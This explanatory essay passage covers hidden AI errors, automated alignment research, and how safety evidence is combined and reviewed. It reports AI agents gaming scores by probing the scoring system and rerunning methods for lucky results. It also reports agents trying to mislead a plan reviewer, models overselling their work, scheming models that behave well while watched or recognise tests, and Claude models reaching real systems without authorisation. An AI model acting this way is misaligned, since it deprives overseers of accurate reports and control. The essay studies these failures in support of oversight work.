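The method requires questions with known answers and a record of how often people get them wrong. An AI company could build a similar collection from old business memos whose flaws came out later, provided it also knew how many readers had missed them. The collection couldn't include mistakes that nobody has discovered, but penalising a model for known ones might teach it to be more careful about similar inferences.

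### Errors that change from run to run

Some mistakes are easier to catch because the model doesn't always make them. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent models' errors are, using a standard formula:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right sales forecast is 100. A model asked many times gives an average answer of 120, and its answers typically differ from that average by about 10. Its bias of 20 contributes 20², or 400, to the average squared error, and its variance contributes 10², or 100. Variance therefore accounts for 20% of the total error of 500, a share that Hägele and colleagues call incoherence. A model with 0% incoherence makes exactly the same mistake every time, while one with 100% incoherence makes random mistakes that average out.

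Researchers tested some of the best models of summer 2025 on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and safety tests. For every model and task, the random share of the error grew as the model reasoned longer or took more actions. The effect of model size was less clear. Larger models' errors were more consistent than smaller models' errors on easy tasks, but at least as random on hard ones. In a separate experiment, small networks learned to imitate a mathematical procedure for finding a minimum. The larger ones reduced their consistent error (bias) much faster than their random error (variance).

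If that pattern held everywhere, it would help people check AI work, because asking again exposes random errors. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model picks the wrong one in 30% of runs. If a user asks five times, the answers will disagree about 83% of the time, and the user will know to look more closely. But if the model gets a question wrong in 98% of runs, all five answers will agree about 90% of the time, just as they would if it got the question right in 98% of runs. The user can't tell these two cases apart, however many times they ask.

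A model's slips in calculation often differ between attempts, but it is likely to repeat a false fact it has learned. This may be why reflect-and-rephrase worked in mathematics but not in general knowledge.

Hard questions make a model reason for longer and also make its answers less consistent, so difficulty alone could explain the link between longer reasoning and less consistent errors. Hägele and colleagues partly address this by comparing attempts at the same problem. Errors became much less consistent when a model happened to reason for longer than it usually did on that problem, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation. But a model may also reason for longer because it is already struggling. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, errors became slightly more consistent, which suggests that extra reasoning isn't harmful in itself.

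The results may also make errors on hard-to-check work look more random than they are. The researchers could measure bias only on tasks with a clear target, such as an answer key or a set of software tests. Training can remove a consistent mistake on those tasks, but not on tasks where the graders make the same mistake. The researchers warn that models may still consistently pursue badly chosen goals that people trained into them.

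### Does skill carry over?

How many of these consistent mistakes remain depends largely on transfer, here meaning how far training on checkable tasks improves work on uncheckable ones.

Dario Amodei expects that training models on tasks that can be verified will also make them much better at tasks that can't. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he was 90% confident that what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within ten years. His one fundamental doubt was about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. He was still almost certain that Anthropic had a reliable path to doing these tasks, because models trained on verifiable tasks were already improving substantially on unverifiable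 ones.

Amodei argues mainly by analogy with pretraining. OpenAI's first GPT model learned from a narrow collection of mostly literary text, and getting better at predicting that text didn't help it much with other kinds. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and began to do things nobody had specifically taught it. Reinforcement learning also started with narrow tasks, such as mathematics competitions, and has since broadened, so Amodei expects models trained this way to gain untaught abilities too.

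Patel objected that if models really generalised, Amodei wouldn't need to distinguish between verifiable and unverifiable tasks, since people learn to do both. Amodei replied that it was a matter of degree. If he is wrong, he said, models will master all verifiable tasks, and many of those skills, but not all, will carry over to unverifiable ones.

The analogy is reasonable, and people who doubted it in the case of GPT-2 were wrong. But in pretraining, the model's prediction can always be compared with the actual next word, while broader reinforcement learning includes more tasks where the score itself may be wrong. Amodei also gave no measurements, and a month earlier Leike had reported little progress at the same company on hard fuzzy tasks. Both could be right if skills carry over well to tasks that people can still judge, such as most writing, and poorly to tasks where people's judgment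 is systematically wrong. Most of Amodei's examples are tasks that people can judge, since they can see whether a Mars mission arrives and say whether they like a novel.

### Twelve models and one experiment

Progress on hard tasks can also be invisible until it is nearly complete. One researcher asked 12 OpenAI models, released over about three years, to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper on AI debate. In the experiment, a small network tries to recognise a handwritten digit from only six pixels. Two players take turns revealing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct version and let each model try three times.

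When attempts were graded only as right or wrong, almost all failed until GPT-5, when the ability seemed to appear suddenly. But models had been meeting more of the requirements since GPT-3.5. All three attempts by GPT-5.6 succeeded. The researcher argues that people who see unusable research ideas from each new model could be overlooking similar progress.

The kinds of failure changed with newer models. GPT-3 wrote code that was obviously nonsense. GPT-4 Turbo left the difficult parts as empty placeholders, which a programmer would soon notice. GPT-4.1 and o3 wrote versions that looked mostly correct but contained subtle errors. One version left out a minus sign on the lying player's turns, which made the two players cooperate instead of compete, but the program would still have run and produced results.

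Hidden errors on this task seem to have been most common in the intermediate models. The earliest models were too weak to make convincing mistakes, and the latest made few mistakes of any kind. If other tasks follow the same course, undetected errors on each one will eventually become rare, but people who keep giving models harder tasks will keep using them at the stage when these errors are most common.

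This was a single task with 36 attempts. It had a correct answer that an expert could turn into a checklist, so it doesn't show that the last stage also arrives on tasks where nobody can write one.

### A Greek exercise that nobody could check

Daniel Filan's *retrospective on my unsupervised elicitation challenge* (2026) describes a small public contest that tested whether people could get good work from a model without being able to judge it. Claude Opus 4.6 got an easy fill-in-the-blank exercise from an Ancient Greek textbook wrong, and the challenge was to get the right answers from the model without knowing any Greek.

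The hard part was the accents, which change with the neighbouring words. The adjective for "Greek", for example, normally has a rising accent on its last syllable, but that accent changes when another word follows. Opus 4.6 adjusted some accents but not others. It could clearly apply the rules, because when Filan translated the passage into English and had the model translate it back, every accent was right.

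Filan received a little over 20 entries, and none that used Opus 4.6 succeeded. People typically asked the model to look for mistakes, or generated many answers and asked it to choose the best. Filan thought these entries were on average worse than the model's answer to the plain question. The model rarely checked the accents, and for some words it never produced the right form, so there was no correct answer to choose. Greenblatt spent about $100 on two runs of a system of cooperating agents, and both were wrong. Another entrant had several models check answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they all approved, but the entrant still had no idea whether the answers were right.

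Just over a week after the contest began, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which did the exercise correctly at the first attempt when allowed to reason. General improvement is a likelier explanation than special training in Greek or a more convenient way of splitting Greek text into pieces. Filan doubts that Anthropic did such training, and a reader who compared the two models found that they split Greek text in essentially the same way.

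The contest therefore gives some support to both sides. Clever prompting and repeated checking failed to remove a consistent error, and ordinary progress removed it without anyone aiming to. But Filan needed some Greek to see that Opus 4.7 had succeeded. Someone with no Greek would have had two confident sets of answers and no way to tell that the second was better. Anthropic has also trained its models on a lot of correct Greek, whereas much of the text about entering new markets may share the memo's mistake.

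### Training without reliable answers

Researchers have tried to encourage transfer directly. In easy-to-hard training, a model learns from easy questions with known answers, in the hope that it will apply the same standard to hard ones. In unsupervised elicitation, the model gets no answers, and the method selects a set of judgments that fit together. This approach can work better than human supervision where people are poor judges. For example, models are far better than people at guessing an author's gender from a writing sample, and in this task one such method clearly beat training on human labels.

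*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested these approaches under less convenient conditions, using Llama 3.1 models to identify true statements. On a set of political claims, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead of truth, although the instructions were plainly about truth. Some methods got worse when nearly all of the training examples were of one kind, as they would be in a search for rare failures. Many were also as confident about questions of political values, which have no factual answer, as about mathematics.

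Combining several methods sometimes helped, but no technique worked reliably on all three problems. The team used fairly small, old models and didn't test every kind of training, so better methods may exist. The team's more lasting point is that a company would use such a method where it had no answers to check against, so it might not learn that the method had failed until something went badly wrong.

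### What Greenblatt expects

In April 2026, Greenblatt wrote that models' ability to make their work look good seemed to be improving faster than the work itself, especially on tasks that were hard to check. Greenblatt still expected rapid progress on overselling and unfinished work, giving a 70% chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year, or at least no longer be among the main obstacles to using AI, and about a 45% chance that they would be almost completely gone. Greenblatt was more confident that models would stop quitting early than that they would stop overselling.

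These forecasts are about tasks as difficult for the models of April 2027 as Greenblatt's were for the models of April 2026. That is the right comparison for someone who will keep giving AI the hardest work it can do. It also makes the forecasts more optimistic than they may look, because a model could easily stop overselling its work on last year's tasks just by becoming able to finish them.

Greenblatt still thought similar problems would very likely persist on the tasks that are hardest to check. With less confidence, Greenblatt also expected them on tasks where a quick review by an expert with AI help isn't enough, and in subtler forms on tasks that are easier to check. Greenblatt was somewhat sceptical that commercial pressure alone would fix the problems that are harder to measure.

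The fall in dishonest summaries among Anthropic's models since April fits the optimistic forecast. The pessimistic forecast will be harder to assess, because most users won't be able to tell whether models still make convincing mistakes on very hard-to-check work in April 2027. Someone would have to pay experts to spend weeks checking a sample of that work, and even that might not settle the matter where the experts disagreed.

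## Is alignment research especially exposed?

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. A leading proposal for keeping up with more capable models is to have AI agents do a growing share of this research. In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues argued that this plan could lead a company to release a dangerous model while believing it was safe, even if none of the agents was scheming.

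They picture a series of models, each helping to check the next. Many copies of Agent 1 work with human researchers on aligning Agent 2. The results go into an overall safety assessment, which here means an estimate of the probability that Agent 2 isn't scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the company deploys Agent 2, which then helps to assess Agent 3. At first, people choose the research directions and write the assessments. Later the agents do most of this work, and people act more like a funding body reading reports on its grants.

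Small risks add up over such a series. If each assessment has a 2% chance of approving a scheming model, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in ten generations is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. The real figure could be higher, because after one mistake a scheming agent would help assess its successor.

### Measuring something else

Someone who wants a model to write better code can test it on programming problems, which are similar to the work they want it to do. But alignment researchers have to rely on proxies, such as honesty tests or the behaviour of weaker models, because a direct test of alignment could be catastrophic.

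They must then judge how much a proxy reveals. Suppose researchers train a small model to lie and find a pattern in its internal activity that shows when it is lying. The experiment may be flawless, but researchers can still only offer opinions on whether the same pattern would appear in a larger model that had learned to lie on its own. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests.

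People currently invent most of the proxies. If agents start inventing them, a flaw in one will spread to all later research that tries to improve the score on that proxy.

### Ten studies that agree

Researchers can also combine sound studies in the wrong way. Suppose ten studies each test whether a new model is scheming. A safe model passes each study 90% of the time, and a scheming one passes 30% of the time. The researchers at first think the model is as likely to be scheming as safe, and it then passes all ten studies.

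If the studies are independent, each pass triples the odds that the model is safe, so ten passes multiply them by 3¹⁰, or 59,049:

P(scheming) = 1 / (1 + 59,049) ≈ 0.002%

Now suppose the studies share an assumption. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the persona selection model, a theory on which an AI assistant behaves like a character it has learned to play. Say there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, and that if it is, every model passes every study. The chances of ten passes are then:

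- for a safe model: 0.9 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.414
- for a scheming model: 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.100

P(scheming) = 0.100 / (0.414 + 0.100) ≈ 19%

The results are the same as before, but the risk is more than ten thousand times higher. More studies of the same kind don't help:

| Studies, all passed | Chance of scheming if independent | Chance of scheming with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 29% |
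| 4 | 1.2% | 13% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 19% |
| 20 | under 0.0000001% | 32% |

After about four passes, each further pass makes the model look more dangerous. Even a safe model should fail one study in ten, so a long perfect record suggests that the studies can't detect problems. By the tenth pass, the chance that the shared assumption is false has risen from 10% to 39%. With nine passes and one failure, the chance of scheming would be only about 0.04%, because the failure would show that the studies work.

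Researchers can look for similar reassurance by running the studies on a model deliberately trained to scheme. If it passes, they know something is wrong. If it fails, they still have to judge whether a model that came to scheme on its own would fail too. Without such a check, they would have to be about 99.97% sure of the shared assumption to get the risk below 0.1%.

These numbers are invented, and real evidence is messier. It is easy to see when two papers use the same technique, but other connections are hidden, and some appear suddenly. For example, if a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't do so fails at the same time. A company could ask an agent to pick the few most important papers, which would be easier to combine, but the assessment would then depend on the agent's choice.

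### Are AI researchers' mistakes harder to spot?

Human alignment researchers also make mistakes and share assumptions, but Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in research done by AI to be harder to identify, for five reasons.

One is the pressure to win approval. People write papers to impress reviewers, but training pushes a model toward approval much harder.

Agents may also make mistakes that a person wouldn't. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model being tested. Models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so an agent could also give the test away in places where no human reviewer would look. But strange mistakes can be easier to catch, because they may stand out and reviewers are less likely to share the assumptions behind them, so they are mainly a problem where nobody thinks to check.

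Agents' work is also more correlated, because copies of one model share the same blind spots. There will be more research to read, and when a safety assessment draws on thousands of papers, there are more chances for hidden connections between them.

The last reason is that, in the distant final stage of the plan, an argument that a superintelligence is safe might depend on concepts that people can't follow. No human reviewer could then find a flaw in it. A proof assistant could at best check the argument's logic, not its assumptions.

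These are reasons to expect a difference, but nobody has measured it. Bowkis and colleagues say only that AI research could contain more errors after human review than equivalent human research. They suggest experiments that would help settle the question. A team could have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, then see which review methods find them. Researchers could also give agents the notes and code from a project whose results came out after the model was trained, then compare the agents' conclusions with the project's.

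### Why not learn from failure?

Physicists abandoned the aether after testing it, and a company can usually survive a bad strategy. But an overconfident safety assessment can lead a company to deploy a misaligned model before anyone finds the mistake. A scheming model has good reason to behave well while people can still correct it, so months of good behaviour would be weak evidence that it is aligned. The first clear sign of the error might be a catastrophe, as in Wentworth's story about slop.

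For now, developers can and do learn from failures, because today's models are too weak for most failures to be irreversible. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an error in a safety investigation that used AI. During some cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 records, using an AI agent to help find the relevant ones, and disclosed three incidents on 30 July.

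The search had missed some records. Anthropic's staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, the outside evaluation group, and found a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as severe. The mistake had survived publication and was found partly because outsiders needed data, but Anthropic corrected it within weeks. This is some reason for optimism about the next few models, though it is less reassuring about a model that could do irreversible damage in those weeks.

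If people can't rely on a second attempt, the agents have to do the hard-to-check parts well the first time. Developers could train them on an easier task and hope the skill carries over. For example, they might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it could then design better ones. But if those tests don't measure honesty, the agent will have learned to predict something else.

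Debate and task splitting have an extra difficulty in alignment research. People might judge every part of a safety assessment correctly and still be left with ten interdependent probabilities that existing methods provide no way to combine. One of the paper's proposals is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people have time to read. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies, and a good prediction would earn a high score. This would make the research much easier to review, but the score would also reward preserving any wrong conclusions.

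### A more hopeful view

Joe Carlsmith is more optimistic in his 2025 essay on automating alignment research. Much alignment work is empirical, such as looking for the causes of a behaviour inside a model or testing whether a monitor catches sabotage. People can judge this work as they judge normal science, by examining the methods, repeating the experiments and testing the predictions. Carlsmith therefore thinks companies have a better chance of safely automating empirical work than conceptual research.

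The empirical work could then help with the conceptual work. Agents could run thousands of experiments on how good behaviour carries over from tasks that people can check to tasks that they can't. They could also compare ways of reviewing arguments in fields where the answers are known, or build better tools for seeing how a model reached a conclusion. Researchers would then have much better methods than they have now when they start automating conceptual work. Carlsmith doesn't think success is assured, partly because a company might not leave enough time for this work.

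Bowkis and colleagues cite Carlsmith's idea of studying how skills carry over as one way to make progress, so the two views are largely compatible. The main disagreement is over how reassuring empirical work should be. Another laboratory can repeat an experiment and confirm the result, but that doesn't settle what the result implies about a stronger model. Carlsmith's plan works if each round of experiments makes judgments about stronger models somewhat more reliable, but fails if the experiments make researchers more confident without making them more accurate.

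### Claude as an alignment researcher

Anthropic has tested how well agents do the empirical part. In its April 2026 trial, the problem was weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model trains a stronger one. The weak model stands for people, and the strong one for a future AI that is smarter than they are. The weak teacher labels some examples, with mistakes, and the strong student learns from the labels. Researchers want the student to end up better than its teacher. They measure this as the performance gap recovered:

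PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the accuracy the student would reach if it learned from correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had two small models judge which of two chatbot replies was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days proposing their own ideas, running experiments and sharing results, and recovered 97%. They worked for 800 hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000. The difference is very large, even though the people had far fewer hours and tried only variations on known methods.

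The methods carried over unevenly to other tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best one recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on programming. Another recovered 75% on mathematics but made programming worse. When the team tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, the improvement was half a percentage point, which could have been chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report describes it as one of the best, and it had recovered only 78% in the original task. The test was therefore a little less discouraging than the summary suggests. The researchers also suspect that their way of eliciting the larger model's judgments was too simple.

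The agents found several ways to game the score. In mathematics, one agent ignored the teacher and chose the most common answer to each problem, because that answer was usually right. In programming, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Some extracted correct answers from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and checking how the score changed. The researchers hadn't predicted any of these tricks. Limiting the number of submissions didn't stop them unless the limit was extremely strict.

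Anthropic says it detected these entries and disqualified them. Researchers often test a method on unfamiliar data to see whether it relies on a quirk of the original set, but that wouldn't have been enough here, because the shortcuts in mathematics and programming worked on the unfamiliar data too. People had to look at how the methods worked, which they could still do in this trial. Wen and colleagues report that understanding and verifying the agents' solutions took far less time than inventing solutions would have. They expect both to become harder if developers reward agents only for results.

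The trial also gives some support to the worry about correlated research. When all nine agents started with the same instructions, they quickly settled on a few similar ideas. Giving each a different starting direction, even a vague one, kept their work more varied and led to better results.

### Ten measurable failures

The next trial, in August 2026, was closer to the work of making a model safe. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, chose ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and breaches of privacy. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train it out of a small model. The agents could see their scores on three to five tests, but the researchers hid another test from them. A method's score was the share of the distance it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result:

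share closed = (trained − untrained) / (perfect − untrained)

The agents' best methods closed between 26% and 96% of this gap, depending on the behaviour. The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden test for all ten behaviours. The improvements mostly persisted when an AI auditor invented new situations to provoke the behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers proposed methods for seven of the behaviours, with up to eight hours each. The best AI method outperformed theirs on all seven. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while six researchers' proposals averaged 20%. The best AI method's lead over the best human proposal was much smaller, at 20%, according to Anthropic. The agents could also try about 150 methods and keep the best one, while the researchers never saw how their ideas scored, so Chen and colleagues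 don't treat this as a direct contest.

Anthropic wrote in its summary that the methods worked without degrading the models' capabilities. But in the full results, the models scored worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. The methods still passed because the test used only 200 prompts, so a drop usually had to exceed about 11 to 13 points for the test to distinguish it from chance. Chen and colleagues say plainly that the check can rule out a collapse but can't show that capability is unchanged, which someone who read only the summary would miss.

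Another copy of Opus 4.8, acting as a monitor, confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%), none of which the researchers reported as a winner. In 26 cases, the agent had rerun the same method in the hope of a lucky score, which one agent described as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In eight, the agent had tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans. The 2.4% leaves out any cheating the monitor missed, and the monitor was the same model as the agents. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning.

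The researchers also tried something closer to the plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. Using only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap within about 60 hours. The version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training closed 72%. The result is impressive, but Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the model's score on the same AI audits that had served as an independent check on the small models, so a good score is weaker evidence here than it was for them.

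Chen and colleagues cite the argument about undetected errors and say they chose tasks where it applies least, because success is measured with a test rather than judged by a fallible person. The trials show that agents can be very good at alignment research when somebody can score the result, but not whether agents can decide what to score. People chose the ten behaviours, read samples from every test before accepting it, and hid one test from the agents. If nobody had thought of a behaviour, there was no test for it, so the agents had no score to improve.

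There is some evidence that models are weaker at this part of the work. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release. The model completed some software tasks that no public model had managed in METR's earlier evaluations. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. This was one task in a quick evaluation, and Anthropic has since released stronger models.

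### A real assessment, checked by outsiders

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains the kind of overall safety assessment that Bowkis and colleagues worry about. It argues that, as of July, the risk of misaligned Anthropic models causing a catastrophe was low. The argument depends on several claims: the models probably lack strong hidden abilities, the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm, severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and safeguards would probably prevent most of the remaining harm.

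Anthropic supports the claim about unnoticed misalignment with four kinds of evidence: its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, an examination of how it trained the current models, and tests of the current models. It concludes from each that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and from all four that it is "very unlikely". Whether the stronger conclusion is justified depends on how independent the four kinds of evidence are from one another. For example, if models recognise tests and behave better during them, the tests of the current models and many of the tests of earlier ones would be misleading. Anthropic lists as a limitation of the report that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

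Outsiders have had different amounts of access to Anthropic's evidence. For the October review of the misalignment section, METR's researchers saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on far more private data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can't repeat most of the assessment. Even with more access, the judgment wasn't easy, because much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

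In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was similarly mixed on misalignment. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

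METR's review therefore shouldn't count as independent confirmation of Anthropic's whole argument. METR agreed with the conclusion but relied mostly on one part of the case, which gets weaker as models become more capable. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If those methods would have given the same answer for a dangerous model, the reassuring result is little evidence of safety.
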